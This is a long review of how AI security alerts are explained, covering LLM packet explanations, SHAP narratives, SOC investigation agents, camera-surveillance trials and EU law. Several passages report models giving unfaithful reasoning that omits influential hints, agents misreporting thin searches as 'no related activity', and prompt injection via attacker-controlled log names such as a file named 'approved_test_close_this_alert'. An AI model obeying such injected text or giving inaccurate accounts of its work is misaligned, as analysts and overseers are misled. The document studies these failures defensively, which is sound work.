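Kaneko, Okada and colleagues, in *PAIEL*, describe a system that explains single network packets to security analysts. The researchers work for Panasonic and presented it at a workshop in February 2026. Their main test case is BACnet, a protocol that building-automation equipment uses to exchange readings and commands. A sample packet from their paper shows the steps:

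1. **Raw event.** The packet contains the command "atomicWriteFile", which has the service number 7, a reference to file 1, and a field that reads "Record Data: 12".
2. **Added context.** The software looks up service number 7 in a database built from the BACnet standard. It also searches the standard for passages that resemble the packet and keeps the one that shares the most keywords with it. It can add information about the devices involved.
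3. **Prompt.** The software sends the packet and the context to a language model. One of its templates tells the model to copy out, word for word, the parts of the context that explain the packet's terms.
4. **Written explanation.** The model describes a request to write to a file, with 12 as the data to be written. Without the added context, the same model wrote that the data was "12 bytes long", a plausible misreading.
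5. **Decision.** The analyst has to judge whether the request was legitimate.

An engineer updating a controller and an intruder tampering with it could send identical packets. To tell them apart, the analyst would have to find out who sent the packet and whether anyone had planned maintenance. Kaneko and colleagues do not report what analysts decided about any packet.

One of the authors, a network expert, rated explanations of 19 recordings that contained alerts from a real building. The context PAIEL adds raised the average relevance score from 3.18 with the plain language model to 3.82, but accuracy, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed (4.86 with the plain model and 4.84 with PAIEL). On public recordings, another language model, GPT-4o, judged that the retrieved text supported 88% of statements for BACnet but only 70% for DNP3, a protocol common in the power industry.

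Seven analysts who specialise in industrial systems then compared the two versions on their own recordings and rated them from 1 to 5.

| Rating by seven analysts | Plain language model | PAIEL |
|---|---|---|
| Would like to use it | 2.57 | 4.29 |
| Shortens the analysis | 3.86 | 4.43 |
| Output is accurate and reliable | 3.50 | 3.83 |
| Output is easy to read | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| Helps tell normal from abnormal traffic | 3.43 | 3.29 |

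The gap in the last row equals a one-point difference from one of the seven analysts. Still, the added context did not help with the judgement that triage depends on, and Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that explaining the protocol is not enough for it. The other ratings are opinions about speed and usefulness, not based on measured times or scored decisions.

### Three sentences that look alike

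PAIEL's text summarises evidence that the software has retrieved. Other systems restate a feature ranking, and a language model can also describe its own reasoning. In an invented example, a company's file server triggers an alert by sending 9.4 GB to an unfamiliar address at 02:10. The assistant's report might contain any of these sentences:

- "The size of the transfer contributed most to the anomaly score." This restates another model's attributions, and the analyst can check it against the ranking.
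- "The server had not contacted this address in the previous 90 days." This summarises retrieved evidence, and the analyst can check it against the logs.
- "I rated this alert as serious because of the size of the transfer." This is the language model's account of its own reasoning. To check it, someone has to change the size, run the model again and see whether the rating changes.

Passing one of these checks does not mean that a sentence of another kind is true. For example, the transfer's size may well have topped the ranking even if the language model would have rated any transfer at 02:10 as serious, regardless of size. An analyst may not know which check to use unless the report labels its sentences by kind.

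### From a correct ranking to an attack story

Suppose the ranking for the file server lists three factors that raised the score: the size of the transfer, then the new destination, then the hour. The assistant writes: "An intruder copied 9.4 GB of company files to a new server under their control, waiting until 02:10 to avoid notice."

The ranking is correct, and the sentence gives the three features in the right order, with the right values and directions. But the ranking doesn't show whether there was an intruder, what the data contained, who controls the destination or why the transfer happened at night. In this example, the company had switched to a new backup provider that afternoon.

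*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes an automatic check for such prose. One language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, and the software compares them with the SHAP table. Another model then lists corrections for the writer, though the check would find nothing to correct in the intruder story.

The check does catch simpler errors, which can be common. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school. Each model received the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table shows the percentage of these features that each model described correctly.

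| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| ministral-14b | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

In 86% of direction errors, the model presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the rejection. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods". The two smallest models made this mistake with more than half of the favourable features, compared with 3% for claude-sonnet-4-6. In about a third of the student cases, all three top features had counted in the student's favour, and two of the models then invented a reason, telling students who had never failed a class that they had faced past challenges.

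The same could easily happen with alerts. If the server had used its regular backup account, that might have lowered the anomaly score. But a model that treats every detail of an alert as suspicious could write that the intruder had stolen the account. A better language model is less likely to make this mistake but could still write the original story, in which every feature is correct.

Catching that story requires checking every claim, including those that mention no feature. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) splits a report into single claims and matches each one with the output of an attack-detection system, which includes the events the system highlighted, their times, and the likely stage of the attack. Unsupported claims fell from 32% with a plain language model to 8%. In a review of 200 reports, the rate of invented events fell from 21.4% to 6.1%. The language model dates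 from 2023, so a current one would probably start from a lower rate.

The software accepts a report once 80% of its claims have support, so up to a fifth may have none. But the measure of support may be too strict, because 28% of claims in template reports counted as unsupported even though the software had filled those templates directly from the detection system's output.

A bigger limitation is that the check compares the text only with the detection system. If that system had wrongly classified the backup as data theft, the claim that someone was stealing files would count as supported.

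### Fluent prose can reassure

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good prose about SHAP values helps judges assess forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the results can only suggest how people would behave.

Prose did not measurably improve accuracy in any of five tasks. In one, the judges estimated the size of the forecast's error and were right 45% of the time without prose, 48% with it, and 46% with prose written about a different week. Their confidence rose slightly with either kind of prose.

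In another task, the researchers falsified the earlier readings used for the forecast, for example by lowering consumption in winter. The judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they had no prose explanation, but only 15% when they had one. The prose accurately described the attributions, but it presented the false readings as if they were sensible.

Prose also made the judges slightly more likely to accept genuine forecasts, at 98% compared with 95%. The researchers estimate that it roughly tripled the odds of a "reliable" verdict for both genuine and falsified data. The judges therefore mainly became more willing to accept everything, rather than worse at telling the two apart. This would be harmful at a water plant where an attacker has falsified a sensor, because operators need to reject its readings.

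### What investigating agents miss

Many newer assistants are agents, which choose their own searches and decide when they have seen enough. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,247 alerts from a recording of a four-day attack on a simulated company network. The attack accounted for 225 of them. The agents could search the surrounding logs and had to dismiss each alert or escalate it to an analyst. The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent's work, all using the language model GPT-4.1. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

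One type of agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but 30.3% when at least one search found records. Part of the difference may be because some attacks are harder to investigate. But an agent can also search for the wrong user or the wrong hour and then write "no related activity found". The analyst will probably take this to mean that there was no related activity on the network, although it is only true of that search. A report should therefore list what the agent searched for and over what period.

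Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In the first approach, the model made most of its changes by reinterpreting evidence it already had.

An agent can also reach the right verdict without investigating much. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alert parroting" for an agent restating the alert without finding anything new. The researchers, who work for Amazon Web Services, tested the company's own agent on 794 simulated cases based on real incidents. Security engineers had listed what a thorough investigation should find in each case.

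The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, but it reported only 41.9% of the expected findings that went beyond the alert. Even this overall figure looks too high, because it equals the result for the best of the four attack categories. The other three ranged from 18.0% to 35.7%, and the average weighted by number of cases is about 34%. An analyst who relied on the agent's reports to contain an attack would not have known about many of the attacker's actions.

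The lowest result was for malicious files, partly because the agent could read only a log of actions in the cloud account. That log does not record what happens inside a machine, so the agent had no evidence from there to cite.

### Seven logins and a confident mistake

Tsegai and colleagues built a system called AIDA to avoid these failures. Its four components are a strategist that decides what to look for, an executor that runs the searches, an adversary that challenges the strategist's conclusion, and a judge that makes the final decision. The adversary sees the conclusion and the evidence but not the strategist's reasoning. The judge may dismiss an alert only if there is evidence of a harmless cause or the search has been thorough enough. AIDA keeps every search result in a permanent record, the ledger.

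In one case, the alert reported a successful login to a mail account from inside the network. The strategist found seven successful logins in three minutes, all from one address. It concluded with 95% confidence that this was an attack, because the logins were too close together for a person and looked scripted.

All the facts were correct and came from the ledger, but the conclusion was wrong. The adversary pointed out that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The judge dismissed the alert. This repeats the intruder story, except that the prose here was based on real log entries. A link to a log entry lets an analyst confirm that an event happened, but not that the report interprets it correctly.

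AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Its judge overturned the strategist 31 times and was right each time. But in a smaller test on 300 alerts, the strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system. Challenging the strategist seems mainly to prevent false alarms, and the improvement in catching attacks probably comes from better searching.

The test was also easier than it looks. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. In hindsight, escalating every alert from those two rules would have worked better than AIDA, catching 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. AIDA caught only one of the five alerts from other phases of the attack. It did well on a second recording, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false alarms, but 20 alerts is a small sample.

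Tsegai and colleagues did not test how analysts use the ledger. The ledger would at least show an analyst the objection as well as the conclusion, as one analyst had proposed to Mink and colleagues.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers test this reasoning by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

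A model's explanation often leaves out something that influenced its answer. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, summarised in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also compares the reasoning text of 12 freely downloadable models with the answers that users see. The models sometimes acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but not in their answer, and almost never the reverse. An analyst who sees only the finished report may therefore miss an influence that the reasoning would have revealed.

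Another method is to change facts in a question and measure how much the answers shift. *Walk the Talk* (2025) applies it to medical exam questions. In one question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, 0.32, compared with 0.10 for the next most influential fact. Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state and often cited facts that mattered much less.

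*Lie to Me* (2026), however, cites a comparison in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the comparison used only one kind of hint. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. An agent that has to combine ten log searches may need its notes, whereas one that recognises a familiar alert may reach a verdict at once and write the reasons afterwards. This is a guess, because the experiments used exam-style questions, not alerts.

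A security team could run such a test itself. Suppose it changes only the severity label, from high to low, on 200 old alerts, and the assistant's verdict changes on 30 of them. If the new reports mention the label in six of those cases, the other 24 reports omit the label that changed the verdict.

An analyst handling one alert may not need a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects what influenced the model. A log entry showing that a web server started a command shell is good evidence whether or not the model used it. Faithfulness matters more to the people who maintain the assistant. If the assistant relies on severity labels without disclosing it in its reports, it will keep dismissing attacks labeled as low severity, and the reports will not show why, even if they are well documented.

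### What prose adds

Prose can express things a ranking can't. In the backup example, an assistant with access to the company's change records could write that the server had moved to a new backup provider that afternoon, and link to the entry. The analyst could then ask whether any other server had contacted the address, and the assistant could run the search. Tsegai and colleagues suggest connecting agents to such records, including account roles and approved maintenance. Explanations based on these records would resemble the reasons that Moosmann and colleagues accepted from analysts.

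*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) presents a structured workflow in which a language model queries the logs to put an alert in context. The workflow does some of the searching that analysts in earlier studies struggled to do in time.

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), one practitioner describes giving a language model a device's documentation along with its log file so that the model could interpret the entries. Another reported good experience with a searchable knowledge base that answers junior analysts' questions about the centre's many systems. Analysts spend a lot of time filling in report templates, and some had tried letting a language model write the text.

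A centre can set requirements for such reports. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) offers a checklist with items such as explaining the conclusion, comparing the event with usual traffic, covering past and related alerts, and requesting missing information. A report that meets all of these requirements could still be wrong, but an analyst would find the mistake more easily.

It is uncertain how often analysts would notice an error in an assistant's explanation. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which security professionals did not benefit from generative AI, failed to notice its errors, and did no better than learners without it. Several of the researchers work for the security vendor CrowdStrike, which has little reason to play down the technology's benefits.

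Ndichu and colleagues found few field tests of any kind of AI alert screening. For assistants that write text, they recommend experiments with human participants to measure invented statements, investigation time and mental workload. They also recommend testing resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Logs contain a lot of text that attackers can control, such as user names and file names. A file named "approved_test_close_this_alert" might influence a language model that reads the name as part of the evidence, though it would fool few analysts.

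## Camera alerts: the Paris Olympics trial and a false gun alarm at a US school

An assistant's written report can mix log entries with guesswork, but a security camera alert can include a picture, often with a box around the suspect object. Most people can recognize a gun or a suitcase, so a picture seems like an ideal explanation. This section tests that idea against two cases, a French trial of AI on security cameras around the 2024 Olympic Games and a false gun alarm at a Maryland school in October 2025.

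### What a box and a heat map show

Software that finds objects in video is usually a neural network trained on images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labeled it. For a new image, the network returns its own boxes, each with four numbers for its position, a label such as "gun", and a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alert.

The box is part of the model's output, so it necessarily shows where the model detected a gun, but it doesn't show why the model applied that label.

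A heat map is meant to show part of the reason for an alert by colouring the pixels that most influenced the score. One simple way to make one is to cover a small patch of the picture with grey, run the model again, record how far the score falls, and repeat this for every patch. In an invented example, a boy holds a dark, crumpled object, and the model gives "gun" a score of 0.82. Covering a piece of the wall lowers the score to 0.81, covering his forearm lowers it to 0.60, and covering the object lowers it to 0.10. The heat map therefore has a bright spot on the object and a fainter one on the forearm.

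The operator already knew from the box that the object mattered, and the map for a real gun could look the same. The map doesn't show whether the model responded to the object's outline, its shine or the fingers around it. The map is more useful when the bright spot is somewhere unexpected. If the spot were on the arm, a developer would suspect that the model had learned to recognise a pose instead of a weapon.

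A box shows the operator where to look, much as the heat maps did for the factory experts in Senoner and colleagues' experiment.

Neither helps much with an abandoned bag, because a single image can't show that a bag is abandoned. The software may combine a detected bag with a rule, for example that nobody has stood beside it for a minute. A heat map explains only the detection. A sentence such as "Bag at the foot of the stairs, nobody beside it since 18:42" would explain the alert better, and the operator could check it by rewinding the video.

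### Eight kinds of event

In May 2023, France passed a law that allowed certain public bodies to run AI software on live video from security cameras until 31 March 2025. They could use it only to protect sports, leisure and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The law banned facial recognition, and a decree limited the software to eight kinds of event:

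- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle moving against the usual direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement, such as people suddenly scattering
- too many people in one place
- a fire breaking out

The four participants were the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP, and the city of Cannes. The law also required an independent evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). At its largest, the trial covered about 800 cameras in about 70 places.

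### An alert without a box

In the French trial, an alert gave the type of event, the camera and the time, but no box around the cause, so the operator had to find it in the picture. SNCF's software outlined people and objects to decide whether to raise an alert, but the system deleted those marked images immediately. Only the staff who set up the cameras could see such markings.

The law may have contributed to this by allowing the software to indicate only which permitted event had occurred. The committee thought that marking the cause could have made checking easier and helped staff to understand false alarms. Among the users, RATP would have liked the feature, but SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the picture without being influenced by the software, in effect a concern about automation bias.

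### What the evaluation found

The table shows the main counts from the evaluation. An alert is "true" if the event the software was set to detect actually occurred.

| Event | User and period | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,222 | 324 | 79% |
| Forbidden zone | SNCF, 56 days | 660 | 233 | 74% |
| Too many people | RATP, Olympics | 305 | 41 | 88% |
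| Too many people | Police, Paralympics | 359 | 42 | 90% |
| Wrong direction | Police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 100% |
| Crowd movement | Police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 42 | 151 | 22% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, 56 days | 206 | 423 | 33% |
| Fire | Police, Paralympics | 4 | 3 | 57% |

The committee judged the software broadly satisfactory for forbidden zones, wrong directions and crowd density, but it still made mistakes. A person standing on a platform can appear to be on the track, because their head and chest overlap the rails in a flat picture. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing venue, animals, insects and branches moving in the wind set off intruder alerts. At a marathon in Cannes, the direction detector was set the wrong way round, and nobody corrected it before the race ended.

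Crowd movements were too rare to judge how well the software detected them. RATP had set the speed threshold so high that it received no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics, and SNCF found that the software could confuse a sudden rush with a group of people walking calmly in the same direction. Users had also set high density thresholds to limit the number of alerts, so the good figures partly reflect cautious settings.

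Abandoned objects were much harder for the software to detect. Of SNCF's 270 alerts during the Olympics, 168 were false. Station furniture caused 94 of these, and puddles, reflections and lighting caused 35. The software also sometimes classed people who were sitting or standing still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects.

Only Cannes tested weapon detection. During its film festival in May 2024, an outstretched arm or someone scratching their nose could trigger an alert, while the software missed some police officers' guns. Staff then chose lower cameras and adjusted the settings, and by the Christmas market the software detected the weapons of soldiers on patrol. It still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for guns.

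The committee rated fire and fall detection very unsatisfactory. The software mistook car headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise for fire, and in Cannes it once took the pavement for a person lying on the ground. Fall detection produced so many false alarms during set-up that the police never used it in live operation.

These counts give little information about missed events, because the users rarely checked whether the system had missed anything. The committee had wanted staff to leave a bag somewhere or walk into a forbidden zone and see whether an alert followed.

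### Correct alerts that nobody needed

RATP's software raised 2,085 alerts during the Olympics, and 1,569 of them were true. Staff in a separate room checked each one and passed only 14 on to the security control room. The committee distinguishes technical errors, where the software was wrong, from operational errors, where it was right but the alert was of no use. An alert about a maintenance worker with permission to be on the tracks is an operational error, similar to the benign triggers in computer security. Similarly, 81 of SNCF's 102 correctly detected objects were cleaning equipment.

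France's human rights commission had warned in 2024 that staff might simply follow the machine's alerts. RATP's staff didn't, since they stopped more than 99% of them. But they had seen hundreds of harmless alerts and security teams were stationed all over the stations, so their behaviour doesn't show how someone would react to a single alert about a gun.

Few alerts led to action. The Paris police sent officers to one intrusion because of the software, and SNCF staff intervened seven times over the whole trial. RATP counts 62 operational interventions, but the committee says these were cases passed on for further checking, only some of which led to an intervention. In Cannes, police went to check one suspected weapon, which turned out to be a blunt katana won at a funfair.

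Exceptional numbers of police and security staff were on duty during the Games, so the software added little. It was most useful in places such as the large, mostly empty area at Vaires-sur-Marne, which had no permanent patrols but which officers on bicycles could reach quickly. Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, notes that the trial attracted a lot of attention before the Games but, according to members of parliament and the committee, did not contribute significantly to the event's security.

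### What operators said, and whether a box would have helped

In Cannes, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts during the 13-day festival. The one police officer on each shift received about two a minute. Officers dealt with 25,639 of the alerts, and none of those required anyone to go and look. Staff called the system discouraging. They were much more positive after later events, by which time the city had raised the alert thresholds and the supplier had improved the settings and the alert screen.

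One Paris police officer told the committee that the technology was "maybe the future, not the present". Others complained that alerts made no sound, so someone had to watch the screen all the time. Railway staff were more enthusiastic, and five of SNCF's six video operators wanted the trials to continue. One said the false alarms didn't bother him, partly because he always understood what had caused them. But SNCF's operators reported that the cause was not always easy to find in the picture.

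A box around the detected object would have made this search faster. If it surrounded a bench or a puddle, the operator could close the alert in a second. For someone who seemed to be on the track, the operator would also need to see the edge of the forbidden zone to check whether the person was inside it. These markings would have reduced the time operators spent on each false alert, though not the number of false alerts.

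Operators could not judge other alerts from the picture alone. If the owner of a suitcase is standing just out of view, a box around the suitcase is correct but unhelpful, while a neighbouring camera would show the owner. RATP's staff routinely checked other cameras for this reason. An operator needs the work schedule to recognise a maintenance worker on the tracks. Most of the alerts that were true but useless were of this kind, so a better picture would have helped little.

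The trial could easily have tested SNCF's concern that the box would influence operators, by showing it to some operators and not others and comparing their speed and mistakes. Nobody did this, so it is unknown whether the box would have made staff accept more false alerts.

In one case, SNCF's software detected someone in a railway tunnel, and the alert led to a formal record of an offence. The record names the operator who saw the person on the live video but does not mention the software. The committee explains that a human established the offence, which is true. But a reader of the record could not tell why the operator was looking at that camera at that moment. If the software flagged some groups of people more often than others, such records would not show it.

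### The trial continues

The committee left it to politicians to decide whether to continue. In February 2025, the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, concluded in a review that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or dropping it. It saw several reasons to extend the trial.

The government's bill for the 2030 Winter Games included an extension of the Paris Olympics trial. According to the record of the Assemblée nationale's law committee, the extension would end in 2028, before those Games begin, and the preparation time for 2024 had been too short. Negotiators from both houses then agreed on the extension and on more ethical guidance for the staff involved, according to a report published by the Sénat.

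A broader security law known as RIPOST followed in 2026, and the Constitutional Council upheld almost all of it that summer. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a critical summary by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, lists algorithmic video surveillance first among the law's main measures. So France has kept the technology and included it in a general security law, although the only official evaluation of the Olympic trial had found its practical value real but limited.

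### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He told the local news site The Banner that he was chatting with friends and eating Doritos, and that he put the empty bag in his pocket. The school's cameras were connected to Omnilert's gun-detection system. The district had used the system since 2023 on more than 7,000 cameras, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*.

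The exact times come from district records as summarised by an automated news digest, Particle.news' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos*, so they are less certain than the order of events:

1. **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert's system flagged a possible gun.
2. **By 7:06.** The district's safety staff had looked at the alert and cancelled it.
3. **7:17.** The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the county police.
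4. **About 7:23.** Police arrived, pointed their guns at Allen and ordered him to the ground. They handcuffed and searched him, and found the bag.

District officials said the principal had not seen the cancellation when the resource officer asked for support, according to Particle.news' *Bodycam Shows Teen Handcuffed After AI Flags Doritos Bag as Gun*. The police said they had responded to a report of a person with a weapon, and that their response was appropriate given the information they had received.

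By then, the alert had been cancelled for about 17 minutes. But "possible gun, since ruled out" had become "a person with a weapon" as it was passed from the camera to the patrol cars, so the officers had to treat an already rejected guess as fact.

### "Working as intended"

According to Particle.news, Omnilert said the image closely resembled a firearm and the system had worked as designed by having the image verified and forwarding it for assessment. The district also said the technology had worked as intended. Both blamed poor lighting for the error, and Omnilert declined to release the image.

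The claim is fair if the system's only task is to send doubtful pictures to people who can judge them. The software will inevitably make such errors. If each of the district's 7,000 cameras produced one false alert a year, staff would receive about 19 a day. As with network attacks, real guns at schools are so rare that nearly all alerts would be false. A district that buys such a system therefore also needs a reliable way to stop false alerts. The district's safeguard failed that evening, and the effect on Allen was the same whether the software or the people handling its alerts were at fault.

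The school district, the police and county councilman Julian Jones issued a joint statement eight days later. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) says the schools and the police had reviewed their responses and would do more to make sure all staff understood and followed the procedures. The district announced annual retraining and clarified how principals and resource officers should pass on alerts outside school hours. Jones, a former fire chief, told The Banner that there are "multiple failure points" when something goes badly wrong.

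Maryland's Inspector General for Education also investigated. Allen is Black, and many people, including his family, had said the system was racially biased. The Inspector General rejected this claim in a report, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The district said the report confirmed the findings of its internal review, The Banner reported. A single image would be weak evidence for or against bias. Measuring bias would require comparing false-alarm rates for many people of different skin colours holding similar objects in similar light.

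Parker and Pryce report in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained* that political leaders in Baltimore city and county called for a review of their AI security contracts, including the county's $2.6 million deal with Omnilert. But the changes the district announced concern what people do after an alert.

### A picture that anyone can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer, which seems to favour pictures. An operator can see that an object is a bag of crisps without knowing what a SHAP value is. This worked in the first two minutes at Kenwood, when the safety staff looked at the alert, recognised the mistake and cancelled it. Few of the explanations of network or water-plant alerts would have allowed such a quick and correct decision.

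But the image had already passed Omnilert's verification as a possible gun before the district's staff decided that it wasn't one. The two checks may have had different standards, since the first was only meant to establish whether the image deserved a closer look. Even so, people who can all check the same picture may judge it differently, especially in bad light.

A person who looks only at the flagged image has the same evidence as the model, so a crumpled bag that looks like a gun to the model may look like one to the person too. The box drawn around the object adds no evidence and may mislead the viewer into looking for a gun in a dark shape. Video from before the alert is much better evidence. By Allen's account, he had been eating from the bag, so a few minutes of earlier footage would probably have shown what it was. A second camera might have too.

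Keeping and searching more video reduces privacy. I'MTech reports that the IMPETUS project, which also developed a firearm detector, allowed people to view and store the detector's images only when the software detected a weapon. This rule protects passers-by, but it may leave a reviewer without the earlier footage that would clear someone.

None of this would have changed the outcome at Kenwood by itself. A heat map might have shown the safety staff that the model had reacted to the shape of the bag, but they had already correctly cancelled the alert, and the heat map would not have told the principal that. A principal who sees a gun alert and no sign of a cancellation has good reason to call for help. The software's error started the chain of events, which continued because the cancellation was not passed on.

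RATP avoided this problem by having staff check every alert and stop the false ones before they reached the control room. At Kenwood, the principal could act on the alert without waiting for the review. This is an advantage when the threat is a gun, because waiting would have delayed the response by up to two minutes, and a shooting could start in that time.

A school could still send alerts quickly and prevent most of the harm. The first message could show the picture with the words "under review". The reviewers' decision would then replace it on every screen, for example with "Cancelled at 7:06: the object is a crisp packet". Anyone about to call the police would have to open the latest version first, and the resource officer would pass on the same text. The explanation in this message would come from the person who checked the picture, and everyone else would know from it what to do.

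## European law on the reasons an authority must give

The officers at Kenwood High School found the bag within minutes, so it was soon clear what had caused the alert. A search can't explain an alert in the same way when software flags an airline passenger because of details in a booking. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what authorities owe such passengers in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case that a Belgian human rights organisation brought against Belgium's passenger-data law.

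### Screening airline passengers

Under an EU directive of 2016, airlines send their booking data to a passenger information unit in each country. The data include the route, the means of payment, the luggage and the travel agency. The unit's software compares them with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which describe travel patterns associated with terrorism or serious crime. An official must then review each match manually before passing it to the police or another authority. That authority may not take a decision that significantly affects the passenger solely because of the automated match.

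The review matters because most matches are wrong. According to the judgment, officials rejected the matches for at least five of every six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019. The Court left the directive in force but interpreted it strictly. The units must give their officials objective criteria for the review and keep records of it. If an official's conclusion differs from the software's result, the police should normally prefer the official's conclusion.

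### The argument from opacity

The Court also ruled that the units may not use self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. One reason was the wording of the directive, since criteria that a system rewrites by itself are not pre-determined. The other reason was opacity. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, quotes the Court's concern that it might be impossible to understand "the reason why a given program arrived at a positive match". Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

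1. People whose rights an authority may have violated are entitled to an effective remedy before a court.
2. To use that remedy, they have to be able to judge whether the decision was mistaken or discriminatory, and the court has to be able to check.
3. For this, they and the court need to know why the program selected them. The official who reviews the match needs to know too.
4. With an opaque self-learning system, it may be impossible to find out.
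5. Such a system may therefore deprive people of an effective remedy.

One objection to the third step is that an official could investigate each passenger from scratch, and a court could then review the official's reasons and ignore the program's. This would catch mistakes about individuals but miss discrimination in how the program selected them. If the program selected mostly members of one minority, the official might judge every case correctly, but nobody would have checked the passengers the program had not selected.

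The fourth step depends on the technology. A unit could train a short decision tree on past cases, and people could then read it, approve it and freeze it. Anyone could follow such a tree, and it could not change its own criteria. The Court did not rule on this kind of model, but its reasoning seems to allow one.

A feature ranking is meant to address the fourth step for models that people cannot read. In an invented example, the average passenger scores 0.35, the threshold is 0.70 and one passenger scores 0.82. Paying in cash adds 0.22 to that passenger's score, the choice of travel agency adds 0.18 and booking two days before departure adds 0.12, while checked luggage subtracts 0.05. The official could start by asking whether the passenger had an ordinary reason to pay in cash.

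The ranking does not show whether the criteria are lawful or whether cash payment has any real connection with terrorism. If the travel agency mainly serves one ethnic community, its score of 0.18 could reflect indirect discrimination, but establishing that would require comparing how often the software selects passengers from different groups. Even a perfectly faithful ranking would fall short of what the Court requires once a case reaches a judge. The judge, and normally the passenger, must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the program applies them. A ranking also does not address the first reason, because it does not stop a model from rewriting its own criteria.

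A court can question an official and set aside a decision whose grounds turn out to be inadequate, even though people can be opaque too. The security analysts who made correct decisions without valid reasons are an example of this opacity.

The ruling interprets one directive and does not directly govern a city's cameras. But the right to an effective remedy applies wherever authorities act under EU law. Kuşkonmaz, in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, also expected the ruling to begin a new phase in the wider debate about automated analysis of personal data.

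### What counts as meaningful information

The Court said more about the content of an explanation in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile operator had refused CK a €10-a-month phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated CK's credit as insufficient.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to such a decision can ask the organisation responsible for "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the Vienna court hearing the dispute thought this information should include the data used, the mathematical formula behind the score and the value given to CK for each factor. The CJEU started from the purpose of the explanation, which its press release describes as enabling the person to understand and challenge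 the decision.

The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement. Suppose a company discloses the formula score = 610 + 2.4a − 35b + 0.9c. This describes the model completely, but it doesn't help a customer who doesn't know what the letters stand for, what values the company entered or what the pass mark was. The explanation "You would have passed if our records had not shown an unpaid bill from March" gives much less information about the model, but it allows a customer who has paid the bill to point out the error.

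In a similar example, the Court suggested that for profiling of this kind, it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a SHAP ranking cannot reliably replace, as the pump and tank example in the opening section showed.

The words "actually applied" also legally require explanations to be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK information that suggested good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. If a company claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests.

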